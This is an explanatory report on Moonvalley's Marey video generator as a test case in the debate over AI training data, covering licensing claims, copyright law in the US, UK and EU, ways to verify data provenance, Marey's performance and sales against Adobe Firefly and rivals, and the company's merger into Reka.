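# Moonvalley as a test case in the debate over AI training data, consent and copyright

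## The argument over training data and where Moonvalley came in

Moonvalley is a Canadian artificial intelligence company that makes video-generation software. In July 2025 it opened its main product, a model called Marey, to the public and said it had trained Marey only on footage it had licensed. That was unusual. Most start-ups that build video generators don't disclose their training data, and when Moonvalley announced the model, VentureBeat wrote that, as best it could tell, most had used huge collections of video from the web and other archives, with or without the owners' permission. Developers who defended this practice had argued, among other things, that nobody could build a strong model any other way. Campaigners for artists' rights and some commentators took Marey as evidence against that claim.

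### How developers train a video generator

A video generator is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers show it examples and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. Naeem Talukdar, Moonvalley's chief executive, told VentureBeat that Marey is a "diffusion-transformer" model. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the diffusion part for still images. Developers add random noise to a picture in steps, give the network the noisy version and have it predict the noise. Better predictions lead to smaller corrections to the weights. After enough rounds, the network can start from pure noise and remove it until a new picture is left.

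With video, the network also has to keep frames consistent over time, so that a ball leaving someone's hand in one frame is in a plausible position in the next. The transformer half helps by letting the network relate each part of a clip to the other parts. Captions on the training clips link words to what is on the screen, so a typed prompt can later steer the result.

In symbols, a typical training step takes a clip $x$ and mixes in noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = a_t x + b_t \epsilon$, where $t$ sets how much noise there is. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

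$$\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the network's guess and $c$ is the caption. The copyright problem is the $x$. Nobody can run this calculation without having the clip, or some encoding of it, on a machine.

In practice, developers make several copies of the footage. They download it, remove duplicates and poor material, and convert the rest to a common format. They often also compress it with a second network, an autoencoder, which keeps recurring features such as shapes and textures and discards the individual pixels. British law covers copies in any medium, so the download is plainly a copy. It is still debated whether the compressed version is one too, since it may or may not keep the original's creative expression.

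A separate dispute concerns what the finished model retains from its training data. Google told the UK government that its models hold "learned relationships" and are not databases, but other respondents disagree. Models sometimes memorise material that appears repeatedly in training. A Munich court held that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, because the lyrics appeared in its answers. In London, the High Court found no evidence that Stability AI's image generator contained pictures from the photo agency Getty Images, so it did not treat the model itself as an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has appealed.

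The risk of memorisation rises as a dataset gets smaller and more repetitive. This is somewhat awkward for anyone training on licensed footage, because they have less of it. A licence may well cover the copying, but a studio still doesn't want a generated shot that reproduces someone else's footage.

### Where the footage comes from

Scraped data is material that developers copy from the internet in bulk without asking the rights holders. Willison (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, summarised a report by the news site 404 Media on leaked internal messages from the chip-maker Nvidia. Nvidia staff were collecting video, mostly from YouTube, for a model called Cosmos. They used a downloading tool and rotating internet addresses to collect millions of videos, maybe hundreds of millions. Scraping isn't automatically unlawful. Some of the material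 is out of copyright or free to reuse, and the courts are still considering the rest.

Licensed data is material that developers use under an agreement with whoever holds the rights. The agreement permits the copying and usually sets conditions, for example on what the developer may do with the trained model. The rights holder may not be the person who made the work. Reddit has struck deals that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts, and nobody had to ask those users because they had granted Reddit the necessary rights when they accepted its terms of service. Something similar can happen with footage. Adobe trained its Firefly video model on licensed material and its own stock library, "to the consternation of some contributors", as VentureBeat put it. Beyond a valid licence, campaigners for opt-in consent want the creator or owner to give permission specifically for AI training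 before it happens.

Anyone may also use openly licensed and public-domain works. Open licences, such as Creative Commons, allow copying on certain conditions, often that the user credits the source. Public-domain works have no copyright, usually because it has expired. Public-domain films are mostly very old, so they are not much help in training a model to produce modern high-definition shots. Usable text is easier to find. DIYPhotography's *Can Ethically Trained AI Video Model Actually Work?* mentions a language model trained on more than eight terabytes of open and public-domain text. The same article complains that Moonvalley had yet to show that its training material was in the public domain, but Moonvalley never claimed that it was. The company says it licensed its footage, and licensed footage remains under copyright.

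### What the law allows

In the United States the argument turns on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges apply it case by case and weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative" (roughly, whether it does something new with the work);
2. the nature of the work, since a film has more creative content than a manual;
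3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

None of these is explicitly about whether the copier had an alternative, so even conclusive proof that developers can do without scraping would not settle a fair use case. It would matter most under the fourth factor. If AI companies buy training footage, an owner can argue that a company that takes footage for free has cost them a sale. The company can reply that this argument is circular, because a missed licence fee is a loss only if the law required a licence.

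Courts have not settled the matter. More than 70 AI copyright cases have reportedly begun in the US, most of them involving fair use. Two district court rulings of June 2025, on books used by Anthropic and Meta, addressed only the records before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The first appeal ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer in September 2026, Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on summaries written by the editors of Westlaw, a rival service. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), and stressed that Ross was building a competing product. A video generator that competes with the stock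 libraries it learned from looks somewhat similar. But the judges emphasized that theirs was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, so the comparison is untested.

Britain has no general fair use doctrine, but it has a narrow text and data mining exception that lets people copy works for computer analysis in non-commercial research. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that this is of little use to most AI companies. In December 2024 the government proposed a much wider exception that would also cover commercial training. Under the proposal, developers could copy a work unless its owner had opted out. Unlike opt-in consent, this would let them train on the work of a photographer who had never heard of the scheme.

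The EU already has a rule of this kind, and developers and copyright owners there still disagree about what counts as a valid objection. Most respondents to the British consultation rejected the idea, and in March 2026 the government said it was no longer its preferred option. Nothing has replaced it yet. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote to the minister in October that the government had not yet set out what regulatory action it would take (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

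### "Impossible"

OpenAI (2024) put the developers' case bluntly in evidence to a House of Lords committee, which had asked what options there were for building models without copyrighted data. The company answered in December 2023 that copyright covers almost everything people write, draw or photograph, including forum posts and scraps of code, so it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that using only books and drawings from more than a century ago "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

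This claim is weaker than it first appears because it refers to all "copyrighted" material, not just unlicensed material. OpenAI's evidence lists licensed material as a source of training data and mentions a deal with the Associated Press. Even if everything Moonvalley says about Marey is true, it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because Moonvalley's licensed footage is copyrighted too. OpenAI also wrote its evidence for an inquiry into language models, which need text in quantities that may be much harder to license than a library of film clips.

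Marey could refute a looser claim, that a company has to scrape data to build a strong model. Talukdar described this view to reporters in March 2025. "The industry default to date has been that it can't be done," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Moonvalley introduces a ‘clean’ generative video AI model for cinema and advertising* (2025), and he thought the fair use arguments had grown out of developers' belief that they had no choice. He was describing his rivals' position while promoting a competing product. He told VentureBeat that people had thought it technically infeasible to build a cutting-edge video model without scraped data, and added, "We proved otherwise." Marey was still available by invitation only at the time.

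OpenAI made a different argument in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), telling the British government that compulsory licensing would favour the largest technology firms, which already hold large amounts of data and have the profits to license whatever else they need. Smaller challengers, among which OpenAI counted itself, would fall behind. This is a claim about who can afford to build a model with permission, so a single working model does much less to refute it. A start-up that paid for its footage and made a living from the result would weaken the claim, while one that ran out of money would support it.

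### The company

Moonvalley dates from 2023. Its co-founders are Talukdar, John Thomas, Mikołaj Bińkowski and Mateusz Malinowski, a former researcher at Google's DeepMind laboratory who became its chief scientific officer. It raised a first round of $70 million towards the end of 2024. (VentureBeat treated this as news the following March, but Advanced Television's *Asteria, Moonvalley build clean AI model for Hollywood* (2024) was already describing the money as raised on 18 December.)

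The December news was that Moonvalley had partnered with Asteria, a film and animation studio that Bryn Mooser runs and co-founded with the actor Natasha Lyonne. The two companies were building a model together, named after Étienne-Jules Marey, a French pioneer of high-speed photography. Mooser wanted to use the model "to end data scraping once and for all".

They announced Marey on 12 March 2025, with a waiting list, and Moonvalley opened it to paying subscribers on 8 July. Talukdar told The Logic (2025) that studios were using it for background footage and B-roll, the filler shots editors cut between main scenes. On 14 July the company announced another $84 million in funding, bringing its total to $154 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fully licensed generative video AI model startup Moonvalley raises $84M* (2025). The new investors included Creative Artists Agency, one of Hollywood's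 main talent agencies, and Comcast Ventures. Runway, a rival that faces a class action over its training data, had reportedly raised about $270 million by that spring. Moonvalley merged into another AI company, Reka, in 2026.

### What one working model can prove

One counterexample, however odd or expensive, is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, so a fairly small company could matter a great deal in this argument. But the example has to be what its makers say it is. People have looked to Marey for proof of three separate things: that the data was licensed, that the model was good enough to sustain a business, and that the people who made the footage agreed. The following sections test each of these.

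The first question is factual, and Moonvalley has most of the information needed to answer it. The company's description of its data has also shifted slightly. The data was described as "owned by the company" in December 2024, as owned and licensed by March 2025, and as "exclusively licensed" in Moonvalley's July release. These may well be loose descriptions of the same collection, but they differ in meaning. Another question is how much of the pipeline the licensing covers. In *Founders’ Roundtable*, Talukdar, Malinowski and colleagues define a commercially safe model as one whose content was all licensed for commercial use. Talukdar concedes that someone could ask whether every piece of machine learning in the pipeline was trained on clean data, and calls this "a very deep rabbit hole". For example, a model that writes captions for the training clips might itself have been trained on scraped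 images.

Quality matters because nobody ever denied that a company could train a poor model on licensed footage. OpenAI already allowed for that with its phrase "interesting experiment." The founders say that licensed footage is scarcer and less varied than what a scraper can collect, so the architecture has to be much better to compensate. Malinowski counters that licensed footage is often better than random YouTube clips, so a developer needs less of it. He may be right, but Marey's performance can't prove it. Bińkowski says the company could not train a clean model and an ordinary one to compare them, because it does a big training run only once. If Marey falls short of a rival, the data, the budget or the design may be to blame, and if it does well, any of the three may deserve the credit.

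Agreement is the easiest of the three to overlook because a licence looks so much like it. A production company can sell its archive for training under a sound contract while the camera operator and the people on screen learn about the sale from the news, or never. That contract may satisfy someone who objects to scraping because it breaks the law, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody asked the artists.

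## What is known about where Marey's training data came from

Most of what the public knows about Marey's training data comes from Moonvalley and its partner studio, Asteria. They described the data several times between November 2024 and the end of 2025, and their descriptions don't quite match.

### The company's account, in order

Talukdar gave an early account of the data's sources in November 2024, before Moonvalley had a finished model. According to TechCrunch's *Moonvalley wants to build more ethical video models*, the company was using only licensed data from content owners who had "opted in", and it planned to let creators request the removal of their work from its models. Moonvalley bought the videos as packaged datasets from unnamed data brokers, who arranged the licenses.

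A month later, the joint announcement with Asteria, as reported by Advanced Television, described Marey as relying "exclusively" on data "owned by the company". It was unclear which company this meant, but ETCentric's *Asteria and Moonvalley Team Up on Ethical AI for Hollywood* (2025) took it to be Asteria. By March, the description had changed to owned or fully licensed data, according to ETCentric's *Moonvalley and Asteria Unveil Cinematic GenVid Model Marey* (2025). In July, Talukdar said in an interview for Tech Brew's *A ‘clean’ video generator could help Hollywood dodge legal risks* (2025) that Moonvalley had trained Marey entirely on videos licensed from the rights holders. This description no longer included owned footage.

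Asteria's film library could explain some of this. The studio is closely tied to XTR, a documentary producer with a large back catalogue, and its executives could reasonably call that footage their own. Reports of the relationship conflict. SiliconANGLE reported that Asteria owns XTR, Variety reported that XTR owned Asteria, and PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an ‘Ethical’ AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* describes Asteria as XTR's new name. Perhaps the December announcement described the studio's share of the footage, the November interview described the brokers' share, and the March wording covered both. That is a guess, since none of these articles reports that XTR's films were used for training. Documentary makers also rarely own every shot in their films. They often license archive clips for one production, and such a licence wouldn't obviously cover AI training.

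Another possibility is that Moonvalley used "owned" loosely. It had bought datasets, and a press officer might well describe those as owned. But buying a copy of a clip doesn't transfer the copyright, and Talukdar later described licences that expire, which nobody needs for footage they own. The word "exclusively" is also hard to explain this way, because if the company owned all of the data in December, the owners said in November to have opted in had contributed none of it.

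### Suppliers, prices and hours

Talukdar told Tech Brew that the footage came from independent studios, filmmakers and videographers, from film communities around the world, and from film students with "tons of B-roll" they weren't using. He had told VentureBeat in March that Moonvalley spent several months building direct relationships with creators and that most new suppliers were now approaching the company. This sounds different from buying packaged datasets, though Moonvalley could have done both. A spokesperson was still referring to data collection contractors that month, so the company apparently still used middlemen. That matters for consent, because a videographer whose footage is sold through a broker knows only what the broker told her about the deal.

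Moonvalley generally paid by the hour or minute of footage, under fixed-term licences. In March, Talukdar gave terms of four and 12 months as examples. By July he was saying that a licence lasted for the length of training, usually around two years, and that the right to generate video with the finished model was perpetual. A creator might therefore be paid again if Moonvalley wanted to keep training on her clip, but the existing model could still generate video after her licence ended.

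This is hard to reconcile with the removal plan of November 2024. Deleting a clip from the dataset does not remove its influence on the weights of a model already trained on it, and the reliable way to do that is to train again without the clip. Moonvalley's researchers have said they do a big training run only once. A creator who asked for removal might therefore only keep her clip out of the next model.

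Talukdar wouldn't tell TechCrunch what Moonvalley paid. For comparison, Adobe was reportedly offering about $120 for every 40 to 45 minutes of video, or $160 to $180 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 hours would cost less than $2 million, while a million hours would cost at least $160 million, more than the $154 million Moonvalley had raised in total by July 2025. Knowing the number of hours would make it much easier to judge whether the company's account is plausible and whether anyone else could afford to copy it. Moonvalley didn't give that number in these interviews and announcements, and it didn't name its outside suppliers.

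Some developers name their data suppliers. *MarDini* (Liu, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental video model trained only on a licensed dataset from Shutterstock, the stock-footage company. The paper appeared five months before Moonvalley launched what it called the first fully clean model. A start-up has reasons to keep its suppliers secret that academics don't, such as confidentiality clauses or the fear that a rival will outbid it. Still, knowing even one supplier's name gives outsiders somewhere to start asking questions.

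Even less is known about any ready-made parts in Marey. Besides the network that removes noise, a video generator usually needs a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and an autoencoder, which compresses the footage. Developers often take these from someone else, who may have trained them on scraped material. Talukdar called the question of the whole pipeline a "rabbit hole" in his discussion with colleagues, but he didn't say which parts of Marey, if any, came from other developers. Before it changed direction, Moonvalley had also released two models to its Discord community, for anime- and fantasy-style clips. It is unclear whether it reused anything from them in Marey.

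### How reporters blurred the claim

When Marey opened to the public, Futurism reported that Moonvalley claimed to have trained it entirely on public-domain films. Tom's Guide ran an inaccurate headline, *The first truly copyright-free AI video generator has arrived*. Fortune (2025) wrote in December that the tool used "open-license content" or material it had explicit permission to use. Talukdar had told Tech Brew that Marey didn't train on any public-domain works, and Moonvalley's product page, *Built to Match Your Ambition*, mentions only licensed footage.

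These mistakes led some sceptics to question a claim Moonvalley hadn't made. Futurism, for example, cautioned that it remained to be seen whether the data "truly was publicly licensed". Readers who think the films were in the public domain also have no reason to ask the more interesting question of whether the filmmakers agreed, since anyone can use a public-domain film without permission or payment.

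### Doubts about the account, and the replies

Outsiders have to take Moonvalley's word for all this. Bryn Mooser of Asteria says that every frame and every dataset is documented and defensible, according to *Sora 2 Shook Hollywood* (Barmack, 2025). If so, somebody could check the records, but Mooser's assurance doesn't verify them. Moonvalley does have a strong commercial reason to be truthful, because it sells to studios whose lawyers worry about where training data comes from.

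An indemnity, a promise to cover customers' losses if someone sues them, would be better evidence because the company would be risking its own money on the claim. Moonvalley said in 2024 that it planned to protect users this way. But in March 2025 a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company's indemnity covered only its data collection contractors. The policy may have changed since then.

Marey's quick development is weak evidence that Moonvalley scraped its training data. Variety reported that the two companies had developed the model over six months, and ETCentric remarked that they must have done something technically unusual to build a professional-grade model so quickly from such a specific dataset. But the December announcement described a year-long collaboration, and two of the founders, Malinowski and Bińkowski, had already studied video generation at DeepMind. The speed might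 be slightly better evidence that Moonvalley used some ready-made components, which would save a lot of time but may fall outside the licensing claim.

Probably the most serious doubt, raised by PetaPixel, is that creators may have agreed to a licence's terms long before generative AI existed. Moonvalley can reply that it was signing fixed-term training licences in 2024 and 2025, when any filmmaker would have known what AI training meant. That is a good answer for a film student who sold her spare B-roll directly, but a weaker one for footage that came through a broker, because the public doesn't know what the brokers' contracts said or when the creators signed them.

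The following case is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that it happened at Moonvalley. In 2014 a videographer uploads forty clips of harbour traffic to a stock library. She keeps the copyright, but the contract lets the library sublicense her clips for any purpose, in any medium "now known or later devised". Ten years later the library licenses its catalogue to a data broker for AI training, and the broker sells a dataset to a developer. Because there is a contract at every step, the developer can truthfully say that it licensed the footage, and the library can say that it opted in, even though the videographer hasn't heard about either deal.

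She might argue in court that the old wording doesn't cover AI training, and she might win. If she loses, the developer has a valid licence but still lacks her opt-in consent. Even an email saying the library would include her clips unless she objected would only have given her an opt-out, and she could easily have missed the email.

### Adobe's version of the problem

Something similar happened at Adobe, whose Firefly models are the best-known alternative to scraping. Adobe trained them largely on Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators sell licences to their work. Some of these contributors were unhappy to learn that their pictures were being used to build a possible competitor. Creative Bloq reported that, while Firefly was still in beta, Adobe said contributors could not opt out but that it was exploring the possibility. In September 2026 Adobe was still telling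 contributors that it offered no opt-out. It says the terms they had already accepted permit the training.

Adobe has paid eligible contributors an annual bonus since 2023, based on how much of their material it considered for training and how often customers licensed it. Adobe sets the amount at its discretion, so the contributors can't negotiate over it.

The other complaint was about the images used for training. In April 2024 Bloomberg revealed that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated images, including some from Midjourney, a rival trained on images scraped from the web. The report, reprinted as The Star's *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), put the AI-generated share at about 5%. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock, where they had to label them as AI-generated but didn't have to name the tool. In June 2023 an Adobe employee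 had written that the public version of Firefly would exclude such images, but by September the company had decided to include them.

Adobe answered that it moderates every image submitted to Stock to keep out other people's intellectual property, recognisable characters and logos. Moderation checks what is visible in an image, but the critics objected to how the tool that made the image was trained. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, thought that training on AI-generated images probably didn't make Firefly any less commercially safe, but that it did undermine the idea that Firefly was different from its rivals. Some Adobe staff had objected too. The company hasn't backed down. The bonus it paid in September 2026 covered generative AI content considered for training over the previous year, along with photos and video.

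Adobe has nonetheless published more about its data than Moonvalley disclosed in the interviews above. Adobe's (2025) summary for Firefly Image Model 5, prepared under EU rules, lists more than a billion images and between 10,000 and a million hours of video. It also includes synthetic images from Adobe's own models. But the official form only has a heading for synthetic data that the developer made or commissioned, so a Midjourney picture uploaded by a contributor wouldn't appear there.

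### What could verify the claim

Certification is the cheapest option. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies AI models whose developers had permission to use their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all the data to be licensed by contract from someone entitled to license it, available under an open licence, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The developer must also keep records and check its suppliers' rights. Each year, the developer sends in a written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews and may follow with a request for more information. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year after that.

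Fairly Trained's rules require any third-party model in the system to meet the same standard. Its *Updating our individual model certification* explains that a company can certify just one part if it tells users which parts aren't covered. The rules are less strict about consent and accept a licence from a stock library, so the harbour clips would pass.

Neither Moonvalley nor Adobe appears on a December 2025 copy of Fairly Trained's list of certified companies. Their absence is weak evidence that they weren't certified, because the list also omits Jen and Kits AI, two music companies whose models Fairly Trained says it has certified.

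Since 1 January 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required developers of certain generative AI systems to describe their training data on their websites (Weil, *AI Transparency Data Disclosures*, 2025). The description must include whether the datasets are copyright-protected, purchased, licensed or in the public domain, when the developer first used them, and whether it used synthetic data (Goodwin, 2025). A proper disclosure for Marey would clear up the confusion between "owned" and "licensed". It isn't established whether Moonvalley has posted one, and since the merger it could be on Reka's site instead.

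The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content for general-purpose models, which the Commission could begin enforcing in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries by then, thought another 20 were missing, and gave most of those it assessed a C for transparency (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Adobe (2026) published a summary for its video model in August, but it isn't clear whether Moonvalley has filed one for Marey or whether Marey falls under the rule.

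Even a properly completed form might reveal little about a model like Marey. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises rights holders detailed descriptions of private datasets as well as public ones. But in the section on commercial licences, Adobe wrote only "Yes" and "Image and video". It also confirmed that it had obtained private datasets from other third parties, but wrote "N/A" where it could have listed them. AIAL's *Adobe Firefly* scores Adobe's summary at about 72% for transparency overall and under 17% for the part on private data. Moonvalley says it licensed all of Marey's training data, so nearly all of its answers would fall in that part.

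An independent auditor could go further by drawing clips at random from the training set, matching each to a licence, and following the chain of contracts back to whoever shot the footage. If she checks $n$ clips and finds no bad ones, she can be 95% confident that the bad share is below roughly $3/n$. So 300 clean clips would put the limit at about 1%, which could still mean as many as 100,000 clips without proper permission in a set of ten million. She would also need the training logs to confirm that the developer used the files she was shown. And she would have to decide whether to look for a valid licence or for the creator's own agreement, because the harbour clips have the first but not the second. Moonvalley may have let a studio or an investor do something like this, but if so, the results aren't public.

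Courts can compel much more disclosure. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement, and on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge in California approved a procedure that both sides had agreed on for handing over Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes the terms. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the image and video datasets behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model. It must then copy everything, including captions and metadata, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. It must also supply an inventory and declare, under penalty of perjury, that it left nothing out. The signer must be named, and the studios can question them under oath.

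That is far more than any certificate or public summary requires, and it applies to Midjourney because the company was sued. A company that licenses its footage gives people less reason to sue, so its records are more likely to stay closed. A videographer who believed a broker had sold her clips without the right to do so could sue and ask for Moonvalley's files. If she succeeded, her lawyers and experts would probably see them under a similar arrangement, but the public still might not.

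## How Marey performed and sold beside Adobe Firefly and models trained on scraped video

Even if all of Marey's training video was properly licensed, the model would be a weak answer to companies that train on scraped video if filmmakers didn't want to use it. Marey did badly in the most detailed independent test, and Moonvalley stopped selling subscriptions to individuals less than nine months after its public launch. It is hard to tell how much the licensing contributed to either outcome.

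### What Moonvalley sold

At its public release in July 2025, Marey produced 1080p clips at cinema's standard 24 frames per second. Clips could last up to five seconds, enough for one short shot. That limit was normal for a public video generator at the time, according to TechCrunch's *Moonvalley’s ‘ethical’ AI video model for filmmakers is now publicly available*.

Moonvalley put more emphasis on the controls. A user could draw a path for an object to follow, or turn a still image into a 3D scene and move a virtual camera through it. Motion transfer copied movement from an existing video onto a new subject, and pose transfer did the same for a performer's gestures. No Film School's *The First Ethically Trained and Commercially Safe AI Video Model* also lists keyframing, where the user supplies several images and the model generates the motion between them. These tools could matter a lot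 to an editor who needs one particular shot.

Subscriptions cost $14.99 a month for 100 credits, $34.99 for 250 and $149.99 for 1,000. The top plan gave no discount per credit over the bottom one. Moonvalley also offered studios and brands custom models built on their own material.

Moonvalley also sold Marey through other companies. *Marey launches on Fal.ai* (Truong, 2025) announced a version for developers to use in their own software. The design tool FLORA offered Marey clips of up to ten seconds, according to its *Marey (by Moonvalley)*. In *Firefly adds new video capabilities, industry leading AI models* (2025), Adobe said it would soon add Marey to Firefly Boards, where people sketch out ideas and storyboards.

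### Tests and testimonials

In their December 2024 release, Asteria and Moonvalley promised that Marey would be the best video model and "the only one that can be used inside Hollywood". Moonvalley claims on its product page that the model interprets complex prompts "with consistent accuracy" and that its frames have no visible glitches.

The reviewers behind Curious Refuge's *Marey by Moonvalley*, who test AI tools for filmmakers, found glitches in every shot. They put Marey through 18 tests, from single portraits to crowd scenes, and gave it 3.2 out of 10. That is the average of five scores:

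| Category | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 4.1 |
| Motion quality | 3.4 |
| Prompt adherence | 3.1 |
| Temporal consistency (whether things stay the same between frames) | 2.7 |
| Style and cinematic realism | 2.6 |

Marey did best with a simple prompt, a woman hailing a cab, though it left out the coffee cup and clipboard she was supposed to have. In harder scenes, hands warped, props disappeared, and a cheering crowd in a bar became a smear of colour. The reviewers placed Marey near the bottom of the AI video tools and didn't recommend it for finished work.

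This is a single review, and it isn't very rigorous. It omits how many attempts each prompt got and who scored the results. It calls motion one of Marey's weakest categories, even though motion has the second-highest score. It also concentrates on written prompts and barely covers the camera and trajectory controls. The reviewers also score harshly. Curious Refuge's *Runway Gen-4* gave that model, from one of Marey's main rivals, 4.3 out of 10 while saying that it could produce beautiful video. The gap of about one point between the two models is probably more informative than Marey's low score alone.

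A larger comparison comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which ranks video models by Elo score, a system borrowed from chess. People see two clips made from the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the winning model gains points. The Decoder reported that on 30 November 2025 Runway's newer Gen-4.5 was first with 1,247 points, ahead of Google's Veo 3 with 1,226, Kling 2.5 with 1,225 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro with 1,206. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance that viewers prefer model A to model B is

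$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. Gen-4.5 would therefore beat Sora 2 Pro only about 56% of the time, so these models were close. It isn't established whether Artificial Analysis ever ranked Marey. Talukdar's claim to have built a cutting-edge model on licensed data needed a result like this, and Moonvalley's publicity offered adjectives.

Some filmmakers liked Marey. Ángel Manuel Soto told TechCrunch that AI could cut production costs by 20% to 40%. PetaPixel reported that he also said it would let people in places like Puerto Rico, where he comes from, make films that no financier would back. Hussein Dembel Sow, a Senegalese screenwriter and filmmaker, praised Marey in similar terms, but in Moonvalley's press release. Both men talked mainly about cost and access, and any good video generator would offer much the same.

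Productions confirmed to have used Marey are harder to find than praise for it. Asteria made *All Heart*, an animated short by the Oscar-winning directors Michael Govier and Will McCormack that combines hand animation with AI. The directors said in a joint statement published by Digital Media Net that AI had saved them time and given them more freedom over the art direction. In September 2025, Asteria was also working on a short by the director c. Craig Patterson, according to Business Wire. It isn't established that Marey generated shots for either film. Asteria was also hardly an independent customer, since Moonvalley's July release calls it "Moonvalley's studio" and The Cinematography Podcast's *Bryn Mooser and Paul Trillo of Asteria on AI in filmmaking* (2025) describes the two companies as having merged.

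Talukdar said studios were using Marey for background footage, but it isn't clear which studios he meant or what they paid. Creative Artists Agency and Comcast Ventures were investors, but not necessarily customers. In The Ankler's *Sora 2 Shook Hollywood*, Mooser called getting Hollywood to adopt new tools "a pain in the ass" and said this had surprised Google and OpenAI too.

### Adobe sells both kinds

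Adobe had also built a video model mostly from licensed material, and it could reach customers much more easily. It began selling its Firefly video model in February 2025, five months before Marey. According to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s AI Video Model Launches, Available Through New Premium Firefly Video/Audio Plans* (2025), the plans cost $9.99 a month for up to 20 five-second clips and $29.99 for up to 70, or roughly 50 and 43 cents per clip.

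Reviewers disagreed about whether Firefly was worth the money. PetaPixel's *Adobe's AI Video Generator is Nowhere Near Ready to Charge $30* (2025) said it wasn't good enough to justify either price. GZERO Media's *Adobe's Firefly is impressive and promises it's copyright safe* described a test prompt for a dog in a car in which the road contorted behind it, but still called Firefly one of the better video generators available.

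Adobe had an established software business that could support Firefly video through a lukewarm reception, though it isn't clear how much money the video model makes. Lowpass' *Adobe’s Firefly video generator is a reality check for AI filmmaking* explains that Adobe built the model into Premiere Pro, its video-editing program, so editors already paying for Premiere could try it there. Moonvalley had to find its customers from scratch.

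Adobe also began selling other companies' models. By July 2025 it had added Runway's Gen-4 and Google's Veo 3 to Firefly, and fxguide's *Adobe Firefly doubles down on control, choice, and scale* describes customers choosing between Adobe's "safe" models and a growing list from partners. This is some evidence against the idea that professionals would insist on licensed training data, since Adobe knows those professionals well and evidently expected many of them to want the other models too. Professionals may be using the partner models only for storyboards and early ideas, where the legal risk is lower, and switching to the safe model for the final shot, but even then they would be using the licensed model for only part of the job.

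### The companies facing lawsuits

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes image and video generators, alleging that it used their intellectual property in training without permission. The case was still at the evidence stage in September 2026.

People who posted videos on YouTube have filed a proposed class action accusing Runway of wrongfully scraping those videos to train its system. A federal judge in New York has refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. This early ruling means that the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, but the creators still have to prove them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), among other things, bans people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A claim about bypassing locks might succeed even if a court decided that the training itself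 was fair use.

Investors didn't seem very worried about the legal risk of Runway's training data. Bloomberg Law's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (February 2026) reported that Runway had raised $315 million from General Atlantic, Nvidia, Fidelity and others, citing an unnamed person familiar with the deal for the valuation. The round was more than twice what Moonvalley had raised in total. A class action over Runway's training data had been public since at least March 2025, so the investors presumably knew about the risk and judged it worth taking.

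### The takeover by Reka

Moonvalley dropped individual subscribers first. In a notice on its website, it told them renewals would stop on 23 March 2026 and advised them to download any clips they wanted to keep. It would continue to work with studios and other large customers.

In May, The Information reported that Reka had acquired Moonvalley. Moonvalley's owners received Reka shares instead of cash, according to DigitalToday's summary, and the price isn't public. Reka was a fairly young start-up that the data company Snowflake had considered buying for $1 billion in 2024. That deal fell through, and Reka moved from building frontier models to selling software that searches and analyses images and video.

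Reka announced the merger in a statement dated 9 June. Malinowski and Bińkowski joined Reka's research leadership, along with a team of researchers and engineers. They would work on "physical AI", meaning models for robots and other machines that act in the real world. Reka's main project is a World Language Action Model, which is supposed to observe a scene, simulate what happens next and select an action.

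The move has some logic to it. A network that can generate the next few seconds of a falling glass has learned something about how glasses fall, and a robot could use such predictions to test a movement before making it. But the new work needs different footage. Reka has collected more than 10,000 hours of first-person video of household tasks, which a film archive is unlikely to contain.

Reka's statement doesn't mention Marey. Adobe's *Generative AI model retirement* (2026) lists Marey as deprecated on 11 June, the day the wire service carried the merger news. The timing may be a coincidence, because Adobe retired two versions of Veo on the same day and Sora 2 in July. Adobe gives only general reasons for retiring models, such as low usage or the end of a contract. Moonvalley's product page still advertises Marey and doesn't mention Reka.

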